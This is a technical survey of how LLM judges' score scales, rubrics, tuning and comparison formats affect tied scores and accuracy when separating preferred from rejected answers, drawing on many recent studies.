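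LLM-based methods that had to give whole-number ratings often tied more than 40–60% of the time. These methods include both plain prompts to GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-27B, and more elaborate systems for evaluating ideas, so the range isn't the tie rate of any one model. Half-credit accuracy on the conference pairs was 58.0% for GPT-5.5, 58.4% for DeepSeek, 60.6% for GLM and 62.8% for Qwen. If we assume GPT-5.5 tied half of these pairs, it would have been right on 33% of all pairs and wrong on 17%, or right on about two-thirds of the pairs it didn't tie.

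These pairs are hard, and their labels are imperfect. Xin and colleagues had people judge 200 of the comparisons from the ideas alone, and the people's top choice matched the paper's outcome 84.5% of the time. The same models did much better than on these pairs when they judged 50 pairs of LLM-written ideas that experts had compared directly, with accuracies from 76% to 91%.

The benchmark also shows that a judge can rarely tie and still be inaccurate. General-purpose reward models, which output decimals, tied far less often than the prompted judges but stayed close to 50% accuracy on the conference pairs. Xin and colleagues trained their own reward model on similar pairs of ideas. It tied on less than 1% of the conference pairs and reached about 68% accuracy.

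Other recent tests lack comparable labels or use a different method. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge tied 60% of 7,000 pairs despite having a 0–100 scale. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, judges tied 39.1% of 534 pairs of runs by the two strongest systems, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Many of those ties could be correct, since the two systems may have done equally good work. Some of the decisions are also questionable because GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the three judges, and its scores for Claude Opus 5 were 1.8 points lower than those of the other two.

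Newer judges may tie less often. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports much lower tie rates on high-quality translations for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash than for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its tests included pairwise judging, so the result may not carry over to scores given one at a time.

Zhang and Yang found the lowest tie rates. Among all possible pairs of 48 research proposals, GPT-5.5 tied 17.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro tied 16%, about the rate expected if a judge used six scores equally often. The proposals included 12 sound ones and 12 with known flaws, which should be easier to tell apart than two decent answers to one question. These results show that a recent judge can spread its scores when quality varies widely, but we can't infer from them how often it would tie a chosen and a rejected response.

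### What changes when the judge changes

Developers often replace a judge when a newer model comes out, and may assume the newer one is better. Yang and colleagues tested this on four datasets by comparing Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive releases from MiniMax. They mostly used pairwise judging and excluded examples labeled as ties, so their results concern accuracy rather than tie rates.

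Increasing Qwen3 from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a reliable improvement on two of the datasets, but no other step up in size did so on any dataset. None of the MiniMax updates made a reliable difference. Going from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy from 46% to 68% on LLMBar but left it at about 77% on PandaLM. No judge was best on every dataset, so the ranking from the Tülu audit may not hold on other datasets.

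Changing the judge can also change how often scores tie. *UXBench* (2026), which tests the user experience of AI assistants, had several models rate the same outputs one at a time. Judges based on Google's Gemini often rated more than 90% of a model's outputs "Good". At a rate of 90%, two randomly chosen outputs would both be "Good" 81% of the time. GPT-5.2 was much harsher on most models from other developers and ranked the GPT models highest. Its scores separated the models more clearly, but perhaps partly because it favoured GPT models.

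The most extreme case is from Zhang and Yang, who compared older and newer versions of the same judges on research proposals. After version changes, 18% of pairs were tied for Qwen and 26% for Gemma. After a minor update to Mistral-Small, from version 3.1 to 3.2, 86% were tied. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so both proposals in a pair would be expected to get that score about 86% of the time (0.93²), which accounts for practically all of the ties.

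The new version's output otherwise looked normal. It wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Changing the temperature made no real difference to its scores. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning helped somewhat. The share of the 48 test proposals that received the most common score fell from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the temperature. The same version still distinguished good work from bad in code review.

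The update also replaced 59% of the proposals in the judge's top 30%. Only part of that was due to the new version, since the old one changed 38% of its own selection when it scored the proposals a second time. The new version changed only 2.7% between runs, but this is weak evidence that it is more reliable. With 86% of pairs tied, a fixed tie-breaking rule chose most of the list and made the same choices each time.

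## Whether a longer scale separates the answers

Giving the judge ten scores instead of five removed many ties on the Tülu pairs but barely improved accuracy. That test also changed the rubric's descriptions, so it can't isolate the effect of the scale. Three studies from 2026 come closer to isolating it because they keep the answers, the judges and most of the prompt the same.

### The same answers on three scales

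Gondara and colleagues took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which several models answer each prompt. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano) scored all 15,406 answers in five formats. In two formats the judges compared answers, which introduced slot bias. The other three were pointwise, and their prompts differed only in the last line. The judges had to reply "ACCEPT" or "REJECT" to whether the answer was of acceptable quality in the first, rate it from 1 to 5 in the second, and rate it from 0 ("unusable") to 100 ("flawless") in the third. They replied without reasoning first and always gave their most likely score.

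The ranges below cover the three judges.

| Scale | Pool tie probability | Effective levels | Prompts with a tied top score | Top answer matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

Longer scales clearly produce fewer ties, but the gain is much smaller than the increase in possible scores. The 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many values as the 1–5 scale, but only two to three times as many effective levels.

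Even on the longest scale, 0–100, two or more answers shared the highest score in 40–47% of prompts, so a system looking for the best answer would have to choose between them at random. Only 10–14% of random pairs tie. The rate for prompts is higher partly because four answers form six pairs, which gives a tie more chances to occur. But if a judge drew four scores independently from seven equally used levels, the top score would be tied only 27% of the time, and with ten levels it would be 19%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the similarity of answers to the same prompt.

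The last column of the table gives the share of prompts in which the judge's top answer, after random tie-breaking, was also a top answer according to GPT-4. Choosing an answer at random would give a match on 36% of prompts. Moving from 1–5 to 0–100 raised the share by 2.5 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.4 for Qwen and 5.4 for Nemotron, so some of the newly separated answers were in the right order. Moving from accept-or-reject to 1–5 had raised it more for DeepSeek and Qwen, by 7 to 8 points, but hardly at all for Nemotron.

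*Beyond Yes and No* (2023), an older study of document search, found a similar pattern when it had LLMs label documents by degree of relevance instead of simply as relevant or not. The finer labels produced better rankings, even on datasets whose own labels were only yes or no, but adding still more labels did not always help. The rankings used the probabilities of the labels, so the finer labels did more than break ties between printed verdicts. One explanation the study offers is that they lead the model to account for subtler differences. A longer scale might therefore change how a judge evaluates an answer as well as how it reports the result.

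### Why 101 scores are worth only seven to ten

Each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores on the 0–100 scale, and most of the scores it gave were multiples of five (99.6% for DeepSeek, 95.9% for Qwen and 74.7% for Nemotron). The scale has only 21 multiples of five, so a judge that used nothing else could give at most 21 different scores.

The rest of the loss comes from DeepSeek's uneven use of the scale. It gave 70.2% of the answers a score of 85, 75, 45 or 65. Even if it had used those four scores equally often, the probability of a tie on one of them would be 0.702² / 4, or about 0.12. Its overall tie probability was 0.14, so those four scores produced more than four-fifths of its ties.

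Nemotron gave scores that weren't multiples of five more often than the other judges, but its scores agreed least with GPT-4's. An unusual score like 83 is therefore not in itself a sign of more careful judgment. The number of different scores a judge uses also depends on how many answers it reads. With a third of the answers, the number of different scores DeepSeek used fell from 37 to about 28, while its number of effective levels stayed at 7.0.

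For years, LLM judges have used few of the values available on long scales. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, collected 64,000 ratings of news summaries from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a 1–100 scale. Most were between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers and especially at 90 and 95. The models rarely gave a 92 and almost never gave a score below 60. GPT-5, a newer model, still gave only about 20 different scores on Landesberg's 0–100 scale.

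Stureborg and colleagues also tested which scale made GPT-4's ratings follow those of human experts most closely. The average rank correlation rose from 0.34 on a 1–5 scale to 0.43 on 1–10, then fell to 0.38 on 1–100. Letting GPT-4 add or subtract a third of a point on the 1–5 scale, like the plus and minus in school grades, gave 0.41. The best scale depended on what GPT-4 was rating. The 1–100 scale did better than 1–10 on coherence, but did worse on fluency than every other method they tried.

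### Thirteen scales and the pull of round numbers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, varied the scale much more freely. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, instruction following and open-ended requests. The model then scored its own answers on thirteen scales, including ordinary ones such as 0–5 and 0–100 and odd ones such as −5 to 2 and 0.74 to 1.48. They asked it for one number on the scale, based on correctness, completeness and quality, without saying what any particular number meant. They then converted all the scores to a 0–100 range to compare them.

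On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave 78.9% of the answers a 5, so 62% of random pairs tie at 5 (0.789²). The scale therefore has at most 1.6 effective levels, fewer than the two of an evenly used accept-or-reject verdict.

Many of those top scores may be deserved. Two correct answers to a mathematics problem, for example, should tie at full marks. GPT-5-mini also gave much lower scores to answers from weaker models. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, its 0–5 scores averaged the equivalent of 96 out of 100 for its own answers and 42 for Llama-3.1-8B's. So it could use the lower part of the scale, although it may also have favoured its own answers.

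In another experiment, Kim and colleagues changed the lowest and highest scores on the scale to see which scores the judge tended to give. Some of the results are below.

| Scale | Most common score | Share of answers with that score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 78.9% |
| 6 to 7 | 7 | 77.9% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% |
| 0.74 to 8.74 | 8.74 | 25.6% |

When the scale ran from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge still tended to give 7.0. That converts to only 80 out of 100, so answers that would have received full marks on a 0–5 scale looked much worse. The converted scores differed from those on the 0–100 scale by more than 10 points for 81.5% of answers, compared with 16% for the equally wide scale from 6 to 7. However, the judge didn't always favor round numbers, since its most common score on a scale from 2.11 to 2.85 was the maximum.

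The language of the prompt also affected the scores. On the scale from 0.74 to 1.48, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 34% of English answers when the prompt was in English, 14% when it was in Chinese and 39% when it was in Japanese. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a related problem with whole numbers. Whether five levels are numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7 affects how well a judge's scores correlate with human ones, even though the ranges should be interchangeable.

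The awkward scales look promising for reducing ties because they stopped most answers from sharing the maximum score. On the scale from 0.74 to 8.74, ties at the most common score account for less than 7% of random pairs, compared with 62% on the 0–5 scale. However, Kim and colleagues do not compare how well the scales separate good answers from bad ones, so the drop in ties could mostly reflect noise that scatters answers from the top score to nearby numbers.

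Shifts in the scores also have little effect on how whole systems compare. GPT-5-mini ranked eight models in the same order on all six scales that Kim and colleagues tested for this, both in mathematics and on Arena-Hard, even where the average score fell by nearly 10 points. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* found similarly stable rankings of individual solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The paper gave two gpt-oss judges three different prompts, one with a 0–7 scale, and the rankings had correlations above 0.9. However, each solution's score was an average of 64 calls, so ties should have been much rarer than with a single whole-number score.

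### Separating correct answers from incorrect ones

Kim and colleagues measured how well different judges separate correct answers from incorrect ones on two benchmarks with known solutions: AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For each judge, they calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with half credit for ties. This is the same as the half-credit accuracy used for preference pairs, except that the two answers usually respond to different questions. A perfect judge gets 1, and one that scores at random gets 0.5.

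| Judge | AUROC | Average gap between correct and incorrect answers (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.934 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.913 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.898 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 23.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.875 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 11.2 |

The choice of judge matters on this test, but a small gap between scores doesn't always mean poor separation. Llama-3.1-70B gave correct answers only 24 points more than incorrect ones on average, about a third of GPT-5.4's gap, but its AUROC was nearly as high. AUROC measures how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, regardless of the margin, so a judge with a narrow spread of scores can still do well if rounding doesn't remove the differences.

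AUROC does not measure how often a judge ties. A judge that gave full marks to every correct answer and to 13% of the incorrect ones would tie on 13% of pairs, make no wrong decisions, and get 0.935. A judge that never tied and chose the correct answer 93.5% of the time would get the same score. The test is also easier than choosing between two decent answers. The prompt includes a reference answer whenever one is available, so a judge could often just check whether the final result matched. GPT-5.4's 0.934 is therefore weak evidence of how it would score the two answers about the Moon, both of which are correct.

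A judge can also be sensitive to the scale and still separate answers fairly well. When Kim and colleagues replaced the 0–5 scale with the 0.74–1.48 scale, Gemma-3-4B's converted scores moved by more than 10 points for 88% of answers, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4 and 16% for Qwen3-8B. Gemma still had a higher AUROC than Qwen3-8B (0.875 against 0.841).

### Telling the judge when to give full marks

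If a judge gives 7.0 on a scale that ends at 7.2, it may not be treating the maximum as the score for an excellent answer. Kim and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One listed every allowed score. The other told the judge to use the maximum for a perfect answer, the minimum for a completely incorrect one and scores in between for partly correct ones.

The second instruction was better at making the scales agree. It cut the share of answers whose scores moved by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 6.2–7.2 scales from 65% to 3% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. On Arena-Hard, where "fully correct" is harder to define, the share fell only from 97% to 72%.

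This agreement came with heavy use of the top score. With the instruction, 95.4% of the MATH-500 answers received the full 7.2, so at least 91% of random pairs tied. On the scale from 0.74 to 1.48, the share of maximum scores across four benchmarks rose from 34% to about three-quarters. Frequent top scores may be right for checking solutions against an answer key. But when a critic has to choose between two good answers, an instruction to give every correct answer full marks would make ties more likely. A developer who wants to separate such answers needs a rubric that gives the top score to only some correct answers.

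### Why people and judges may agree best on a short scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend a short range. They had twelve graduate students and six LLMs rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks on subjects such as toxic language, moral choices and summary quality. Li and colleagues compared each item's average human and LLM scores.

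The study's main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which reaches 1 only if the two sets of scores match exactly. If one group always scores ten points higher than the other, that gap lowers the ICC but not an ordinary correlation. The ICC was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

Li and colleagues let people and models use fractions on every scale. Their prompt for open-ended answers allowed one decimal place, which gives 51 possible scores between 0 and 5. The study therefore tests the range of the numbers rather than comparing six scores with 101, and we can learn little from it about how many values a judge needs.

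The advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 is also small and uneven. Three of the six judges agreed with people at least as well on 0–100 as on 0–5. On MT-Bench, the benchmark closest to ordinary chatbot use, the 0–10 scale produced the highest agreement (0.570, against 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100). Each benchmark had only 25 items, so these differences could easily change with another sample.

A judge can match human ratings closely without separating answers of similar quality. Suppose people rate two answers 4.2 and 4.4 on a 0–5 scale, and a judge gives both a 4. The judge is off by an average of 0.3, or 6% of the scale, but it has tied the answers. Now suppose people rate the same answers 84 and 88 on a 0–100 scale, and the judge gives them 70 and 78. It is off by an average of 12% of the scale, but it scores the better answer higher. A developer who wants scores close to human ratings should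 prefer the first result, and one who is building preference pairs should prefer the second.

The mix of items widens this gap between the two aims. When a collection contains both obviously toxic and harmless sentences, a judge can get a high ICC by getting those large differences right. Li and colleagues warn that agreement among judges similarly looks excellent overall because the clear-cut tasks dominate. On the 0–5 scale, agreement between people and LLMs was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but only 0.582 for summaries and 0.517 for MT-Bench.

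Judges can agree more often on a short scale simply because there are fewer scores to choose from. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how LLMs handle long-term memories about their users, compared scales of five to ten points by having three judges score 30 samples. All three gave the same score to 40% of the samples on the five-point scale and 13.3% on the ten-point scale, which was one reason the benchmark uses five points. Judges choosing scores at random would also all agree more often on the five-point scale (4% of the time against 1%). When *PersistBench* grouped the scores into broader buckets, agreement was 70% on the five-point scale and 63% on the ten-point scale, a difference of two samples. Having fewer scores also makes ties from a single judge more common.

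### Does the scale or the judge decide?

Gondara and colleagues conclude that the format determines how often scores tie, almost independently of the judge. Across their 15 combinations of judge and format, they attribute 97% of the variation in tie probability to the format and 0.4% to the judge. This is hard to reconcile with the audit by Girrbach and colleagues, in which twelve judges using the same 1–5 scale tied between 42% and 69% of the Tülu pairs.

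The two findings are compatible, because the share of variation a factor explains depends on what the researchers varied. Among the pointwise formats that Gondara and colleagues compared, tie probabilities ranged from 10% to 58%, while the three judges differed by only 6 percentage points on the 1–5 scale. When formats differ this much, almost any difference between judges explains a small share of the variation.

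Gondara and colleagues partly correct for this by subtracting the minimum tie probability that each format allows. The format's share then drops to 54%, and 41% comes from particular combinations of judge and format. Qwen, for example, tied the most pairs of the three judges on the 1–5 scale (30%) and the fewest on 0–100 (10%). These differences largely cancel out when averaged over formats, so they add little to the judge's share, but they matter to anyone who has already chosen a scale.

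The Tülu audit used a narrower range of scales and a wider range of judges. Its 24 tie rates come from twelve judges, each using a scale with five possible scores and then one with ten. By the same calculation, the scale accounts for about 55% of the variation in these rates, the judge for 32%, and particular combinations of judge and scale for 13%.

The tie rate also depends on how the answers are paired. Gondara and colleagues' tie probability is for two answers drawn from the whole pool, while the Tülu pairs are answers to the same prompt, which tend to be closer in quality. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of same-prompt pairs on a 0–100 scale, about five times the highest tie rate for random pairs on that scale in Gondara and colleagues' study. The two studies also used different judges and answers, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the pairing.

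A judge's scale also doesn't determine its tie rate over a whole pool. GPT-5-mini must have tied at least 62% of random pairs on Kim and colleagues' 0–5 scale, while Gondara and colleagues' judges tied 24–30% on 1–5. The 97% figure is good evidence against using accept-or-reject verdicts when a developer needs to rank answers. It doesn't help a developer choose between two judges that use the same scale, which requires testing both on pairs as close as the ones they will have to separate.

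## Why judges crowd their scores near one value

Judges often crowd their scores near one value, even on scales with many points. The cause may be the judge's training, the practice of scoring each answer on its own, or the rubric's criteria.

### What tuning does to the scores

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then tune it on examples of instructions and good replies, and often on preference pairs. Nearly all judges are tuned models.

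Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether tuning makes scores bunch together. They had the base and tuned versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rate machine translations in seven language pairs, corrections of grammatical errors in English and Japanese, and the difficulty of words in nine languages. Each model scored each item from 0 to 9 ten times, without giving reasons, and Sato and colleagues averaged the ten scores.

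They measure bunching with kurtosis. To calculate it, they take each score's distance from the average in standard deviations, raise it to the fourth power, average the results and subtract 3, so that a bell curve gets 0. Kurtosis is high when most scores lie very close together and a few lie far away. A judge that gave one score to 99% of items and another to the remaining 1% would have a kurtosis of about 95.

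After tuning, scores often clustered around 8, even where human scores were distributed quite differently. The table shows two of the language pairs, with the base model's figure first and the tuned model's second. The correlations are with human ratings.

| Model | English–German kurtosis | English–German correlation | Nepali–English kurtosis | Nepali–English correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.27 → 128.17 | 0.33 → 0.08 | −0.34 → 0.45 | 0.21 → 0.37 |
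| Mistral 7B | 0.41 → 52.92 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.58 → −0.19 | 0.17 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.53 → 21.05 | 0.33 → 0.35 | −0.64 → −0.95 | 0.32 → 0.45 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.53 → 4.21 | 0.33 → 0.38 | −0.39 → −0.77 | 0.44 → 0.52 |

(For tuned Qwen2 on English–German, one table in the paper gives 21.05, the same as Llama's figure, and two others give 4.21. The first is probably a copying error.)

In the most extreme case, Gemma's English–German scores bunched so tightly that they almost stopped tracking the human ratings. However, kurtosis fell for three of the four models on Nepali and for three on Sinhala. Sato and colleagues suggest this is because tuning data contains little text in these languages. That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama's kurtosis also fell on Russian, from 3.95 to 3.11. Kurtosis rose in 15 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair and fell in the other 13. It rose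 for Gemma on every language pair and for Qwen only on English–German. On grammar, it rose in all 12 combinations.

Kurtosis is also an imperfect guide to ties. A judge that gives an 8 to 80% of answers and a 7 to the rest has a kurtosis of 0.25, about the same as the untuned Gemma, but it gives both answers the same score in 68% of random pairs. A judge that splits its answers evenly between two scores has the lowest possible kurtosis, −2, but ties half of random pairs. Some of the falls in kurtosis may therefore come from scores that split into two clumps.

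Models and datasets with higher kurtosis tended to have lower correlations with human ratings, and the correlation between the two measures was −0.60 for both translation and grammar. This doesn't prove that bunching causes the errors, since some tasks may be harder to rate and also produce more uniform scores. For example, English–German had the most concentrated human ratings of the seven language pairs.

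Despite the bunching, the tuned models' scores usually correlated more strongly with human ratings than the base models' scores did, in 24 of the 28 combinations for translation and 8 of the 12 for grammar. All four declines on translation occurred with Gemma. Sato and colleagues think the base models spread their scores partly because they follow instructions poorly and give somewhat random numbers, so a developer would gain nothing by going back to them.

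Two studies of number choice support the idea that tuning concentrates a model's output. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared how 15 base models and their tuned versions pick a number, and found that every tuned version concentrated its choices more. One base model gave its favourite number a probability of 18%, while its tuned version gave a different favourite 99%. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar change in a Mistral model that, according to its developers, was tuned only on example replies, so training on human preferences can't be the only cause. Neither study involved judging. Repeating one number is clearly an error when a model should choose at random, but a judge may keep giving an 8 because many of the answers are good.

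### Three ways to spread the scores out

Sato and colleagues tried three remedies on the tuned models, using the English–German translations and a set of English grammar corrections.

The simplest remedy tried was a higher temperature, which reduced the bunching, especially in the models that bunched their scores most. But correlation with human ratings was highest at the default temperatures, 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other models.

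Another remedy, calibration, gives more weight to scores that the model uses less often than people do. If a model gives an 8 far more often than human raters do, each 8 among its ten scores for an item counts for less in the average. On translation, calibration cut Mistral's kurtosis from 53 to 3, but its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.20 to 0.15. On grammar, it cut Llama's kurtosis from 3.5 to 1.0, but the correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.02. Like any adjustment to the scores alone, calibration can't separate two items that both got an 8 all ten times.

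Changing the score range worked best, though no single range suited every model. Gemma's correlation on English–German rose from 0.08 on the 0–9 scale to 0.14 on 1–100, which was higher than with either of the other remedies but less than half the base model's correlation. On grammar, Llama did best on 1–5 and Qwen on 0–9. The 1–5 scale usually had the lowest kurtosis, but it also has the fewest values, so it isn't necessarily the best for avoiding ties. Sato and colleagues call the remedy heuristic and recommend choosing the range on validation data.

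These results may not hold for chosen and rejected answers from current models. The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much smaller than most judges in use today. They rated sentences and words instead of long answers, and no test measured whether they could separate two answers to the same prompt. Averaging ten scores also breaks many ties that a single score would leave.

On the English–German translations, three of the four models gave their most common score more often when the text was fluent, as measured by how predictable its words were. The correlations were weak, between −0.19 and −0.31. Current models write fluently whether or not they answer the question well, so a similar effect could move the scores of both responses in a preference pair towards the most common one, but Sato and colleagues did not test this.

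### Nothing to compare with

Girrbach and colleagues blame the high scores in their audit on the lack of a reference, because most answers look strong in isolation. Their audit did not vary whether the judge had something to compare against. Rilke and Sliwka (2026) varied this in *When Algorithms Rate Performance* by having GPT-5-mini rate people's performance one at a time and in groups, to see whether it shares the leniency of human managers.

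In the first test, GPT-5-mini rated the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, on a scale from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 61% of them a 3 and 37% a 4, so two executives drawn at random would tie about half the time.

Rilke and Sliwka then told the model to give a 1 to the worst 20% of executives, a 2 to the next 20% and so on. It gave a 1 to 0.2% of them (one person) when it rated them one at a time, and to 0.8% (four people) when it rated them in groups of five. Rating in groups spread the ratings more, but mostly upwards, and the average rose by 0.11 points.

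This suggests that leniency has little to do with rating one person at a time. However, the prompt gave only the names of the executive and the company, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about them in training. Putting five names together adds no information about any of them. There is also no objective list of the worst 100 executives to check the ratings against.

Job applications make a fairer test because the judge can read what it is rating. Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write applications at five levels of quality and had a separate instance rate them without knowing the levels. On the ordinary scale, the judge mostly gave the worst applications a 2 or a 3 when it read them one at a time. Reading five at a time lowered the average rating by 0.27 points and cut the average error from 0.75 points to 0.51. When the prompt also asked for a fifth of the applications at each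 score, the judge came close to that distribution. Groups of three helped much less. Comparison therefore reduced leniency when the judge could read the differences, but applications written to five set levels probably differ more than two decent answers to one question.

A judge can compare candidates even when it sees only one at a time, if it knows how the group performed. In their last test, Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini rate workers on a typing task one at a time, but gave it the average and spread of all workers' results. Asked to sort the workers into fifths, it put 22% in the bottom fifth and 22% in the top. With the vaguer labels from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", it still gave 57% of them the middle score. A developer could try something similar by describing to a critic what typical, weak and excellent answers look like. The typing task was easier than judging answers, though,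 because the judge received each worker's performance as a number and only had to place it among the others.

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a preference pair. Llama-3.1-8B answered 40 questions normally and then under trivial restrictions, such as a ban on commas, which made its answers much shorter. When GPT-4o-mini scored each answer alone from 1 to 10, it gave the restricted answers scores 3.5% lower on average. When it judged the normal and restricted answers together, it scored the restricted ones 23.4% lower and preferred the normal answer in 97.5% of pairs. For the ban on bullet points, the drop was zero when it scored answers alone and 12.9% when it judged them together.

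Human raters scored the restricted answers from the same model 27% lower for comprehensiveness, and across three models the restricted answers kept only about half of the factual claims. An omission is hard to notice in an answer that reads well, but obvious beside an answer that includes the missing material. The size of the gap between the two tests is less certain, because the scores for single answers combined four qualities, while the side-by-side figure is for comprehensiveness alone. A short answer can lose a lot of detail and still be correct and clear.

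### When both answers meet every criterion

A judge with perfect knowledge of two answers can still give them the same score if the rubric leaves out what makes one better. For example, if a rubric awards a fixed number of points for each criterion met, two answers that meet every criterion both get full marks, whatever their other differences. A better judge or more points per criterion would not separate their scores.

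*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives an example where the question is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the rubric's only criterion is that the answer selects 29. Two answers select 29, but only one justifies the choice correctly. They receive the same score, although the correctly justified answer is clearly better.

Such ties may be common where models already do well. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) examined groups in which all answers received the same rubric score during a model's training. In nearly all of these groups, every answer had met all of the rubric's criteria. A rubric that works well early in training can therefore stop separating answers as the model improves.

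Rubrics also tend to list what an answer should contain, because the faults it could have are much harder to list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was on items that check whether something is present, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Two answers can both contain everything on such a list even if one is also bloated, overconfident or subtly wrong.

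Answers with different strengths can tie as well. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note that different patterns of passes and fails can add up to the same total. If each criterion is worth one point, an answer that is complete but too long ties with one that is short but incomplete. Their alternative estimates quality from the whole pattern and gives more influence to criteria that distinguish the current answers well.

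Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of rubric research, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that rubrics separate poor answers from acceptable ones better than good answers from excellent ones. They cite a legal benchmark in which rubric scores correlated only 0.15 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.91 for pairwise comparison. Legal writing may be especially hard to score with rubrics because its quality is difficult to break into separate criteria.

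### Judges that choose anyway

If a rubric doesn't settle which answer is better, a judge might still pick one when it sees them together. Pan, Xia and colleagues tested this for conflicting criteria in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026). They generated 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as saying which of two numbers is larger, and assessed each answer on five pass-or-fail criteria. In 1,345 pairs, each answer won on at least one criterion, and in 289, the two answers had identical results on all five.

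The strictest test left out the answers and told the judge which one had won on each criterion. The judge could name an overall winner only if that answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the criteria conflicted, the judge had to say that the rubric didn't decide. The instructions banned majority voting.

Without step-by-step reasoning, six open models correctly judged every pair in which the criteria didn't conflict. When the criteria did conflict, the models still named a winner between 9% (Mistral-Small) and 81% (GLM-4) of the time. Many of these choices changed when Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the answers. All 577 choices that stayed the same favored the answer that won on more criteria, although the prompt had banned choosing that way. In a separate test, three models with reasoning violated this ban only twice in 9,720 judgments.

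However, reasoning doesn't supply a missing rule. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger judge, compared the actual answers in 200 conflicting pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. Given the explicit rule, it never picked a winner. Without any rule for trade-offs, it picked one in 44% of the 400 judgments, and about two-thirds of those judgments didn't include the trade-off it had made.

An unstated trade-off can still be a good one. Pan and colleagues also studied people who had rated pairs of AI responses on four criteria and picked an overall winner. When one response won on three criteria and lost on the fourth, people chose the other one overall only 3.9% of the time. When a response won on some criteria and lost on none, they chose the other one 0.9% of the time.

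A critic that adds up points has a built-in rule for trading one criterion against another. With one point per criterion, 518 of the 1,345 conflicts would be ties, because both answers won on the same number of criteria, and the other 827 would have a winner. Whether that winner is the better answer depends on whether the criteria matter equally.

Pan and colleagues' findings about conflicts don't extend to pairs of answers that both meet every criterion. When two answers had the same five results, the judges always called them equal in the strictest test, and nearly always did so when simply asked which answer was better. But the benchmark's answers were short and formulaic, and differed little beyond the listed criteria, so we can't tell whether a judge would reward a better explanation that the rubric doesn't cover, such as the justification in the prime number example.

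### Finding criteria that separate answers

Preference pairs can help find the missing criteria. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a model compares a chosen and a rejected response and proposes criteria that tell them apart. The paper reports that this produces sharper criteria than asking what makes a good response, which tends to produce general descriptions. The prompt in *SibylSense* (2026) also tells the model to avoid criteria that both responses satisfy.

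A criterion can separate many pairs of responses without favouring the better one. *PReMISE* (2026) gives the example of length, which often differs between two responses, though the longer one may be preferred only about half the time. It therefore scores the chosen and rejected responses on each candidate criterion and keeps only the criteria on which the chosen response scores higher in a large enough share of pairs.

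*RuACT* (2026) describes a method for use during training, when no preference labels are available. If every current answer meets a criterion, a model proposes narrower versions of it without seeing the answers. The method then keeps up to three versions that some answers meet and others don't. This guarantees that the scores will differ, but not that the better answers will score higher.

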